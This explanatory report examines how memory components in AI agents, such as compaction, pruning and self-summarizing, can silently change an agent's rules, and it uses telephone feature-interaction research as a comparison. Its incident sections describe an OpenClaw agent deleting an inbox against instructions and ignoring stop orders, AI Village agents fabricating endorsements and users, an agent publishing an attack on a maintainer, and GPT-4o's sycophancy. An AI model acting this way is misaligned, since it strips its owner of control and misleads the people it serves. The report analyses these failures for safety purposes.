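# Value Drift from Interacting Automated Components in AI Agents

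## What is an AI agent made of, and what would count as drift in its values?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as words. It can read files, send email or run code, look at the result, and choose the next step. Some agents run for weeks, and the record of their work becomes too long for the model to read at once, so automated components summarize, delete, rewrite and search parts of it. Value drift is an unauthorized change over time in the rules, priorities or goals that an agent's actions follow. Together, these components can cause value drift even though the model itself stays the same and nobody intends the change.

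The owner of a hypothetical email assistant writes on the first day, "Help me get this inbox under control, and ask before deleting anything." Asking before deleting is a standing rule, meaning an instruction that holds until the owner withdraws it. At least one agent has deleted mail from a real inbox against its owner's instructions.

### One message through the harness

The model at the centre of the assistant can do little on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model as a function from tokens to tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with no persistent state, no way to call other software and no awareness of time. The agent harness, the software around the model, builds the model's input, runs its tools and manages its memory. The model gets information about the assistant's owner only through its context window, the limited amount of text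 it can read at one time. The window has to hold the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools, any retrieved memories, the history so far and room for the answer. Its size is fixed, so the growing history can eventually outgrow it. Claude Fable 5 has a window of 1,000,000 tokens, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), and a few thousand ordinary emails would fill it.

On the first day, the model's context window contains the owner's full message. The model finds forty old newsletters, proposes deleting them and waits for approval. The owner agrees, and the model calls the delete tool. The model follows the owner's rule because the sentence stating it is in the context window when the model decides what to do.

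Some days later the harness runs compaction, which replaces older history with something shorter. In the usual procedure, described in *Slipstream* (2026), the agent pauses, a language model writes a summary, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the original context. Many harnesses do this well before the context window is full, because models tend to get worse as their input grows. *Compaction*, a documentation page from the UK AI Security Institute, lists cruder options that remove old tool results or trim the history to a set percentage.

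The summarizer, the component that writes the summary, is meant to produce a short text that lets the current task continue. OpenAI describes the purpose of compaction as balancing quality, cost and latency. What stays in depends on what *Beyond Compaction* (2026) calls the summarizer's "instantaneous judgment of salience", which may not match what the agent will need later. In the middle of a clean-up, the forty newsletters may seem more important than a rule that has caused no trouble so far. The owner may be unable to check what was kept. OpenAI's compaction, for example, returns an encrypted item that is not meant to be readable by people. The full conversation is usually still stored somewhere, but most deployed agents show the model only the compacted version.

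Notes that the assistant has saved outside the window face the pruner, which deletes entries that look old, unused or redundant. Its job is to keep the store small, quick to search and free of stale facts. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, adopt a scoring formula in which an entry's relevance w falls with the time since something last retrieved it:

w(Δτ) = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

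Here Δτ is the elapsed time, η sets how fast entries fade, and κ sets the shape of the curve. Entries that score below a threshold are removed. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a note that has not been retrieved for 60 days scores about 0.14. A rule about deletion can easily sit unused that long while the assistant files and answers mail. The formula would give it the same score as a note that will never be needed again, even though the rule may still be needed.

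The reflector draws general lessons from finished episodes and stores them to help the agent succeed at future tasks. If the owner approved all forty deletions within seconds, the reflector might store the lesson that the owner trusts the assistant's choices. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of agent memory, *From Storage to Experience*, that once the agent stores such a lesson, it becomes an entry independent of the episode that produced it. Consolidation merges many episodes or notes into fewer, more general ones. It optimizes for compression, and the survey's formal definition requires the resulting rules to be far shorter than the episodes they came from.

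OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, consolidates its memory at 3 a.m. every night by default. Its documentation page, *Dreaming*, lists six weighted signals that determine which notes enter long-term memory: relevance in past searches (0.30), frequency (0.24), variety of the queries that found the note (0.15), recency (0.15), recurrence over several days (0.10) and richness in concepts (0.06). The safeguards include a filter against untrusted material and a cap on how many old entries one rewrite may remove, but none of the six signals measures whether a note restricts what the agent may do.

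Two months in, the owner writes, "Clear out everything from last year's conference." The retriever selects which stored entries the model sees for this task, optimizing for relevance to the request. According to its *Memory overview*, OpenClaw's search combines similarity of meaning with keyword matching. The request will surely bring up notes about the conference. If a rule about asking first still exists, its wording will determine whether the request brings it up too.

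The email assistant does five sensible jobs between receiving the owner's sentence and deleting anything, but none of those jobs is to keep the sentence intact. Software engineers use the term feature interaction for a change in how one feature behaves because another is present, and this could happen in many ways in the email assistant.

### Why behaviour can change while the weights do not

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, put the whole cycle into one line:

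M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t))

M(t) is the agent's memory at session t, H(t) is the dialogue of that session, and U is the write function, which turns old memory and new events into the next memory. U includes summarizing, pruning, reflection and consolidation. The retriever runs later, when the agent reads its memory.

Each output of the formula becomes the next input. If the deletion rule drops out of memory in session 12, the update in session 13 cannot restore it unless the designers let U read the raw record, the unedited log of what people said and the agent did. Likewise, if a rule is slightly distorted, the next rewrite starts from the distorted version.

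In the formal model that Luo and colleagues use, the probability of each action depends on the AI model's weights (the numbers that training sets), a fixed instruction, the current observation and the retrieved memory. A change in the retrieved memory alone may therefore change how the agent acts, even if the weights stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues show that how much an agent forgets depends heavily on U. They planted facts in simulated histories of 50 sessions and gave the same model, gpt-6-luna, different memory systems. A store that kept the raw conversation lost none of the facts. Notes that the model managed for itself lost 9 percent, a running summary lost 56 percent, and a consolidating memory lost 97 percent. The benchmark was not built to test whether rules or priorities are lost in the same way.

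Tallam (2026) tests something closer to values in *Layered Mutability*, with a much smaller experiment. An agent running on gpt-4.1-mini started with a self-description that called for answering carefully and acknowledging uncertainty openly. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories from users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original text. The test tasks were ambiguous and fairly serious, such as handling a suspicious payment. A second model, gpt-4.1, scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 with the original description and no such memories, and 7.0 with the new description and the memories. Restoring the description but keeping the memories lowered the score only to 5.4, so about two thirds of the shift remained (3.4 of 5.0 points).

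The two-thirds figure is weak evidence because it comes from five tasks and one model family, with a language model as judge. But the comparison was well controlled, since the first and last agents had the same weights, self-description and tasks, and differed in what they had stored.

### What counts as value drift

That comparison also suggests a definition. An agent's values have drifted when it answers the same request in the same circumstances by different rules or priorities than before, and nobody with the authority to change those rules or priorities has done so. A model's answers vary from run to run, so one odd reply is weak evidence of drift. A change over many trials in how often the assistant asks before deleting is stronger evidence.

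The definition does not address what the model's "real" values are. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) measures how stored memories about a user shift a model's advice. It likewise tracks only the reasoning that the model expresses and makes no claim about hidden cognition.

Two existing definitions come close but leave out the email assistant. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses "goal drift" for behaviour that diverges from the system prompt, the instructions a developer places at the start of the model's input. The owner gave the assistant its rule in conversation, so breaking that rule would not count. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as a shift in the agent's governing objective "without authorization from an authenticated source". The authorization clause is right, and so is the paper's distinction between drifting from a task and refining it.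 For example, an agent that fixes a login bug and updates a related security library along the way is still on its task. But an assistant that keeps tidying the inbox and only stops asking has kept its objective while losing a limit on how to pursue it. A definition of value drift has to cover such limits as well as goals.

Drift of this kind takes four forms. The simplest is a lost rule, where the summary records the clean-up but leaves out the condition. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, an instruction that a user gave only in conversation can disappear at compaction, whereas the harness rereads the project's main instruction file from disk. Written rules that apply only to certain files can also be lost. They sit in the message history, so compaction, Anthropic says, "summarizes them away with everything else", and they return only when the agent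 opens a matching file again.

A rule can also remain in memory in a weaker or stronger form. "Ask before deleting anything" might become "the user likes to hear about important deletions", which leaves the assistant to decide what is important. Lam and colleagues give a made-up example of a preference getting stronger. A user likes mildly spicy food, but after some rewriting the memory records that the user likes spicy food, then that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. A stronger version of the email assistant's rule might forbid any change to the mailbox without permission, and the assistant would then stop filing emails on its own as well.

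An invented rule is not based on anything the owner laid down. For example, the reflector's lesson from the forty quick approvals could become the rule "newsletters need no confirmation". Lam and colleagues describe the more general failure, in which an agent stores made-up content as truth and later treats it like any other memory.

In the remaining form, the agent applies a preference where it does not belong. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies how stored traits such as cost-consciousness or impatience change the settings an agent passes to its tools in unrelated tasks. Our assistant might correctly remember that its owner wants quick decisions about newsletters, and then decide just as quickly about tax documents. This form is hard to detect by auditing the memory, because every entry can be accurate.

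### Is this only forgetting?

One objection is that an assistant that loses a sentence from its notes has only forgotten something, and people often forget things without their values changing.

The objection is correct about facts. If the assistant loses the name of the owner's accountant, it may fail to find a message or send a reply to the wrong person. That is a real and sometimes serious fault, but the assistant still follows the same rules about what it may do. The same holds when the lost fact leads to a harmful act. An assistant that keeps all mail about lawsuits may delete the wrong message because it no longer knows that the sender is a lawyer, but its priorities have not changed. Once it learns who the sender is, it behaves as it did before.

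Training gives a model some general caution, and it will usually refuse a flagrantly harmful request whatever its notes contain. But no training run included this owner's wish to be asked before emails in this inbox are deleted. *Governance Decay* (2026) calls wishes like this "deployment-specific rules that have no home except the context window". If one of these rules drops out of the window and the retriever does not bring it back, nothing else in the system replaces it. The assistant then deletes the conference emails without asking, even though it has all the facts it needs about them. The paper also warns that norms trained into the weights hide this loss, so a test that covers only those norms gives a false sense of safety.

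The agent as a whole has changed what it will do, and the agent is what can delete email. If a model's values are defined as only what is in its weights, and everything else counts as instruction, then the model's values have not drifted. A rule about email is a minor example of a value, but the same mechanism acts on more important ones.

Several other changes can look like drift from outside. Retraining alters the model's weights, and switching to a newer model replaces them, so a difference in behaviour afterwards has an explanation outside the memory. Deliberate tampering, in which somebody plants or edits stored text to steer the agent, is a security problem. A model can also disobey a stored rule. Anthropic describes stored instructions as "context, not enforced configuration", and OpenClaw's documentation warns that memory "does not enforce policy". A model can therefore ignore an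 intact rule in its context window, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than drift because no component has altered the rule.

Drift is hardest to distinguish from a change that the user wants. If the owner writes "you can delete newsletters without asking from now on", the assistant should change, and a memory system that prevented this would be defective. Lam and colleagues regard telling drift from legitimate updates as an open problem, and warn that strict filters can stop an agent from accepting even a new address. The difficult case is an owner who has approved fifty deletions in a row. This is decent evidence that the owner would approve the next one, but it doesn't withdraw the rule to ask first, and the owner may have said yes so readily because the assistant always asked.

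## Has this happened in real deployments?

This has probably happened in real deployments, although no public incident proves every step. In the case closest to the email assistant, the owner of a real inbox told an agent to wait for approval and then watched it delete mail. She blamed compaction, but nobody has independently confirmed that. The best-documented case is a fault in Claude Code that made the agent lose its own earlier reasoning. Anthropic traced the fault to several components working on the same history, and reported no broken rules. In other incidents, agents kept false beliefs in their notes or could rewrite the file that described their character.

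### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had spent weeks trying OpenClaw on what she called a "toy inbox", a small test account. The agent suggested what to archive or delete, waited for her decision, and did well. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox. According to *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, from Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she told it to "check this inbox too" and suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to."

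The agent began deleting mail without asking. Yue posted screenshots, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes on his blog. The screenshots show the agent running one command after another to clear the inbox. One carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She stopped it by running to the Mac mini that hosted it and killing its processes.

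The screenshots are good evidence for the delete commands and the ignored orders, but they do not show the agent's context window, so they cannot show why it stopped asking. The explanation comes from Yue, who wrote that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction" and that the agent then "lost my original instruction". CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that no session logs or developer postmortem are public. AIChief reports that TechCrunch could not verify what happened. PC Gamer acknowledged that the whole story might be untrue.

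Yue's diagnosis fits the way such harnesses work. Reading an inbox adds email text to the session history, so a large inbox triggers compaction much sooner than a toy one. Her condition existed only in the chat, as commenters pointed out in Tom's Hardware's account, and not in MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. If she is right, the email search and the summarizer both worked as intended, and the volume of mail caused the summarizer to rewrite the text that contained her condition. The agent's comments in the screenshots also fit her diagnosis, since they mention a clean-up goal, a cut-off date and a keep list but no approval. But an agent that still had the condition in its context and ignored it could have written the same comments.

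The comparison between the two inboxes is also weaker than it looks, because the account, the mail and the other work in progress changed along with the size. Before the incident, Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" lines she could find in the agent's instruction files. "Maybe I missed something," she wrote in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. If such a line survived on disk, the harness could have reloaded it after compaction had removed the rule that restrained it, and the remaining instructions would have favoured acting.

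AIChief reports that Yue also suggested the agent fell back on its instructions from the toy inbox. This would explain the deletions only if those instructions allowed them. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the pilot used a "Check with me" prompt as well.

The ignored stop messages are a separate failure, because they were new and the loss of an old instruction cannot explain why they were ignored. OpenClaw reportedly aborts its work when it receives the bare word "stop", but PC Gamer noticed that Yue sent several variations and never that word alone. Her messages may not have triggered the harness's emergency stop, and may instead have been queued as ordinary text while the model was busy.

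Afterwards, Yue asked the agent what had happened. It replied that she was right to be upset and stored a new rule to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". The apology is poor evidence about the cause because Yue's question had reminded the agent of the order. The agent could then acknowledge the violation whether or not the order had been in its context during the deletions.

Accounts disagree on how much mail went:

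- TechBriefly (2026) gives more than 200 emails.
- Windows Central and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* give "hundreds".
- IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* gives no figure and has the agent nearly erasing all her professional correspondence.
- Gizmodo has the entire inbox deleted.
- The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

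The posts these outlets quote contain no number. "Hundreds" is a reasonable guess, but the size of the loss is irrelevant to whether compaction caused it.

It is therefore plausible that the email search and compaction interacted. If it happened as Yue believes, the agent lost a rule, which is the simplest form of value drift.

### Reasoning that vanished on every turn

A firmer diagnosis requires access to both the code and the logs. Anthropic had both in the spring of 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, one of which removed part of the agent's stored history.

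While Claude works on a task, the harness normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for earlier edits and tool calls stay available on later turns. A separate feature, the prompt cache, makes the next request cheaper by storing input the model has already processed, but it drops that input after a period of inactivity. On March 26, Anthropic added a step for sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Since their cached input would already be gone, the harness could clear old reasoning once and send a shorter request, letting the user resume faster and at lower cost. It would then go back to keeping the full reasoning.

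A bug made the clearing repeat on every turn for the rest of the session. Each request to Anthropic's API included an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the message counted as a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current work. Claude kept working, "but increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its course. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

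Anthropic places the bug "at the intersection of" Claude Code's context management, the API and extended thinking (the feature that produces the reasoning). The clearing step acted as a pruner and shared the conversation history with the other components. This is the clearest interaction in any of the incidents, though an ordinary programming error started it. A step that deletes reasoning on every turn would do harm in most harnesses, but here the other components added the loss of reasoning mid-task and the extra cost.

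A change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and an unrelated internal experiment with message queuing made it harder to reproduce. The faulty change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. It affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

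Anthropic reports no case of Claude Code losing a limit on its actions or breaking a standing rule because of this. A limit could be lost this way, though, because an agent's reasoning can include why it left a certain file alone.

The second change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic added it to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, after several weeks of testing had shown no harm. The company later concluded that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". When its engineers removed prompt lines to measure the effect of each, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no figures for the line with and without the other prompt changes, so readers cannot check the combined effect.

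The remaining change lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This traded some quality for speed and did not involve any interaction. But the three changes reached different users on different schedules, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found this hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback.

### False beliefs that survive correction

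Yue's agent and Claude Code apparently lost accurate information, but stored text can also preserve false information. The components that keep an agent on course may then keep it on the wrong course.

Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built a harness in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue* on a public video stream. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the harness replaced the history of actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the existing summaries again every 1,000 turns. The model kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, and plans for contingencies. Every 25 turns, a second instance of the model, Guidance Gemini, read the same context, criticized the play and tried to point out hallucinations. Every 1,000 turns of play would therefore involve about ten summaries and forty critiques.

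In the original game, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes the guard wants tea, which is not in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly concluded that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for an especially bad form of this problem, in which false information about the game spreads across the goals, the summary and other parts of the context. Undoing it can take a very long time, and meanwhile the model may pursue impossible or irrelevant goals. Gemini sometimes let all its Pokémon faint on purpose, which returns the player to the nearest Pokémon Center and takes half their money, when it could have walked out.

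The report attributes such fixations partly to goal-setting and partly to Guidance Gemini, the component whose job included catching them. The summarizer, the goal list and the critic may plausibly have reinforced one another's errors, but the report describes no runs with one of them switched off, and the idea of the tea came from training. In a second run, telling the agent to play as a complete newcomer and disregard prior knowledge of the game avoided several such hallucinations. The change in goals was also limited, since the agent was still trying to finish the game and the harness had left the smaller goals for it to choose.

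The AI Village has produced similar stories over a longer period. AI Digest runs this experiment, in which agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes how their memory worked as of May 2026. After about 40 actions, an agent adds to its memory file and starts a new session. If the file exceeds its maximum length, the agent has to write a shorter version. The model therefore acts as its own summarizer, and its next session starts from what it wrote.

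Gemini 2.5 Pro often clicked the wrong thing and blamed a faulty interface. In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, Tekofsky explains why corrections had little effect. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemini's memory holds 37 notes about interface errors and it records its next wrong click as the 38th. If the staff then explain that the interface is fine, their explanation is one note against 38, and a summarizer that tries to represent the memory fairly will keep the majority view. This can happen without a malfunction at any step.

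Gemini 3 Pro altered a correction when recording it in memory. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes how the Village's director told the agents that Gemini models tended to mistake their own errors for bugs. Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, and they did not reappear. It then recorded that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and did not mention the director. Its conclusion was now correct, but it had left out the warning about its own habits, which was the part most likely to help next time. Kozobarich and Horwitz also report that other agents came to distrust their computers after hearing the Geminis' claims, and stopped attempting tasks they could do. Both writers are outside observers, and they call their article "far from a rigorous or scientific document".

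*What Do We Tell the Humans?*, by Tekofsky, reports that OpenAI's o3 often made up placeholder data and then forgot it was fake. None of the other agents compared had this habit, though the article gives no counts. When o3 got stuck trying to open a Twitter account, for instance, it proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. Tekofsky suspects that when o3 later compresses its memory, it keeps the invented details but loses the note that they are invented.

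The best-traced false belief in the Village concerned a tool that Claude Opus 4.1 had built to check whether people qualify for benefits. The Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered, and it turned them down in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which gave them "social proof". Opus 4.1 stored this claim in its memory next to its own record of the rejection. Over dozens of emails, the claim grew into one that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world.

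The group chat and the memory files plausibly helped this claim persist, but a second batch of emails suggests that the agents did not need them to make false claims. When the same agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists, they invented users and testimonials even though Sonnet 4.5 had not supplied an initial false claim. They usually drifted from the facts after five to ten emails. These models exaggerate when they write promotional email, whatever their memory contains. The stored claim may have determined which exaggeration they repeated.

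In another Village case, in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 found that it had sent duplicate feedback to other agents, although its memory contained a rule to check for its own earlier messages first. It concluded, "Rules in memory don't run themselves." The rule was intact and in the right place, but the model did not act on it, so the case involves no interaction between components, although it resembles a memory failure.

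### A personality file with unknown editors

Most of the false beliefs above concern the world or the agent's own abilities. In another OpenClaw case, the disputed text described the agent's character, and nobody has established who wrote it.

In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. Willison recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long. The proposal, the blog post and a later apology all came within a single 59-hour stretch of activity.

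OpenClaw keeps a description of the agent's character in a file, SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The default template contains the sentence "This file is yours to evolve", and The Decoder notes that either the operator or the agent could have edited the file. The file is meant to keep the agent's character stable between sessions, while permission to edit it lets the agent adapt. This creates a loop, because an agent that has become slightly more combative can record that in the file and start its next session from there.

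MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator later came forward and published the file. It replaces the template's "You are becoming someone" with "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Its instructions include having strong opinions, championing free speech and not standing down. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had considered in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the file might contain an order to retaliate against anyone who crossed the agent. The published version contains no such order, and its "only real rule" begins with an instruction not to be an asshole.

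In a later post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an AI. The 75 percent includes both the possibility that the operator wrote the file more or less as published and the possibility that "value drift occurred through recursive self-editing". Shambaugh gives no separate odds for these and thinks the truth is somewhere between them.

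Spelling mistakes such as "Your a" suggest that a person wrote some of the lines, while other lines resemble AI prose. The operator claims to have sent mostly five-to-ten-word replies and not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file. The operator also says that the agent spent some time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have absorbed material there. But the file contains an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any change. If the agent followed it, the operator would know more than they claim. The operator also has an obvious reason to play down their own part.

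No public log shows who changed which line of the file. The operator also switched among models from several companies, so the agent's behaviour could have shifted even if the file had stayed the same. The agent may plausibly have drifted by editing its own file, but it is also possible that one person wrote a belligerent description and the model followed it, which would not be drift.

### A comparison from training

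In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update changed the model's weights, so this was not value drift in this report's sense, but it is a useful comparison because OpenAI had tested the parts of the update separately.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. During reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the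 changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In this case, the reward signals correspond to an agent's memory components, and the model's weights correspond to the agent's shared state. OpenAI says the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may together have been enough to shift the model's behavior. It calls this an early assessment and reports no results for the model with individual changes removed, so the interaction is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

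OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Results from the standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Testing the parts together is therefore not enough if no test measures the property that changed. In the same way, an agent could lose its approval rule while its results improve on every efficiency test.

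### Why the incidents cannot give a rate

Public reports don't give enough information to estimate how often components change an agent's rules. They leave out how many times agents rewrote a history containing a standing rule, and how many of those rewrites damaged the rule. People run OpenClaw on their own machines, where nobody counts compactions. Many losses also go unnoticed. If an agent loses a rule to ask before deleting things, but deletes only what its owner would have approved, the owner has no reason to complain.

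The cases that become public are unusual. Yue's post had drawn close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed, and her job was a large part of the story. Someone with a less newsworthy job might have told only a few friends about the same problem.

Incident databases are affected by this selection and add some of their own. The AI Incident Database created its entry for Yue's case on June 18, almost four months after the event, with one news report attached. It groups later incidents with the same causes, harms and system as variants of the first, so ten more inbox deletions like this one might not raise its incident count. The OECD's monitor collects cases automatically from the news and relies on AI-generated descriptions. Cases may also be overcounted, since an owner may blame compaction when the model simply ignored a rule. Researchers can measure rates for particular models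 and harnesses in controlled experiments, by planting a rule and counting how often it survives.

The table lists an interaction as "shown" if someone with access to the code or logs traced the fault through more than one component. It lists an interaction as "plausible" if the account fits one but a simpler explanation is also possible.

| Incident | Components | Shared state | Interaction | Change in rules or goals |
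|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw and Yue's inbox, 2026 | Email search, compaction, perhaps instruction files | Session history | Plausible | Lost approval rule, if Yue is right |
| Claude Code's cleared reasoning, 2026 | Pruning step, prompt cache, API, extended thinking | Conversation history | Shown | None reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon, 2025 | Summarizer, goal list, critic | Context window | Plausible | Smaller goals only |
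| AI Village, false beliefs | Memory rewriting, group chat | Memory files, chat | Plausible | Mainly beliefs |
| AI Village, duplicate feedback, 2026 | Memory file, model | Memory file | Absent | None; the model ignored an intact rule |
| OpenClaw and Matplotlib, 2026 | Self-editing, loading at session start | Personality file | Plausible | Unknown, as is the editor |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, 2025 | Reward signals and other training changes | Model weights | Plausible | Yes, but through training |

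## Why can software parts that work alone fail together?

Software parts that work alone can fail together because each one relies on assumptions about its input and surroundings that another part can make false. Telephone engineers were studying this problem in software that followed fixed rules decades before AI agents existed. Most of what they learned applies to an agent's memory, but an agent's components are harder to specify and their effects last longer.

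### Features that undo each other

Telephone companies could offer features such as call forwarding from the 1960s on, once computers controlled the switches that connect calls. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, describes the resulting systems with a simple formula:

B + F1 + F2 + F3 …

B is the base system, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever operation combines them. The plus sign is a little misleading because, unlike adding a number to a sum, adding a feature to a telephone system can change what the existing features do.

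In their review of the field, Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, give a formal test for this:

If F1 ⊨ φ1 and F2 ⊨ φ2, does F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ φ1 ∧ φ2?

Here φ1 and φ2 are the properties that the two features should guarantee, ⊨ means "satisfies", ⊕ combines the features, and ∧ means "and". Each feature satisfies its own property when engineers add it to the base system alone. If the combined system does not satisfy both properties, the features interact.

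For example, Alice's phone has call screening to ensure that her outgoing calls never connect to numbers on a list, and Carol's number is on it. Bob's phone forwards calls to Carol when his line is busy. Each feature works alone. But if Alice calls Bob while he is talking to someone else, the network can either forward the call to Carol, which defeats the screening, or refuse to, which defeats the forwarding. No repair to either feature can satisfy both requirements, so somebody has to decide which one takes priority.

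In a variant from Zave's list, Carol blocks incoming calls from Alice, and Bob forwards all his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature replaces her number with his, because he is responsible for the forwarded leg of the call. The blocking feature applies its rule correctly, but to Bob's number instead of Alice's, so it lets the call through.

Features can also defeat a user's purpose even when their instructions don't conflict. Suppose Bob corresponds with Alice anonymously through a remailer, a service that gives him a stand-in address and forwards her messages to his real one. He then goes on vacation and turns on an automatic reply. When Alice next writes, the reply goes out from his real address, and she learns who he is. Both programs worked as intended, but Bob's anonymity required that no other program reply to Alice directly.

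*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar leak in a hypothetical AI agent that manages a calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. The tools that list events, change events and send email all work correctly. This is a less clear example of working parts failing together than the remailer, because the model made a mistake in writing the email. But the mistake was possible only because one tool had given the model private information and another could send it out.

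### Why engineers cannot check every combination

Interactions were common even among ordinary telephone features. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight features, including Call Waiting, Three-Way Calling and the emergency number 911. The specifications contained 37 interactions across 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Engineers had already identified these interactions, and there were rules for handling many of them, so the count does not give a failure rate.

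One of Griffeth's examples is the "flash", a brief press of the switch that hangs up the phone. Depending on the context, a flash can request a dial tone for a new call, add a person to the current call, switch between two callers or drop the last person who joined. A subscriber with both Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling may want to do several of these things during the same call. The network usually resolves the ambiguity by turning one of the features off.

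Eight features form 28 pairs, and engineers could write a rule for each pair. But eight features can form 247 combinations of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million. Each combination also has many scenarios, because features can become active at different stages of a call and in different parts of the network. Calder and colleagues conclude that neither manual inspection nor simple testing is tractable in general. Different developers usually add features at different times and test them in isolation, so it may be nobody's job to check a given combination.

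Even perfect tests of the separate parts could not guarantee that the combined system is safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves, in a formal model of AI systems, that two agents may reach a forbidden goal by combining their capabilities even if neither can reach it alone. The counterexample deliberately uses only three capabilities, and it gives no estimate of how often safe parts form an unsafe system.

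### Some interactions are wanted

Some interactions are useful, so it would be a mistake to prevent them all. Zave complains that most of the literature assumes interactions are bad, and gives the example of a physician who calls patients from home. One feature shows the patient the physician's professional number instead of the home number. If the patient calls back later, another feature routes the call to wherever the physician is. Together the features protect the physician's privacy and still let the patient get through.

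The formal test cannot distinguish wanted interactions from unwanted ones. Suppose a phone has both voice mail and call forwarding for when the line is busy, and the designers have given forwarding priority. Voice mail then does not answer when the line is busy, contrary to its description. The test reports an interaction, even though the designers intended this behavior.

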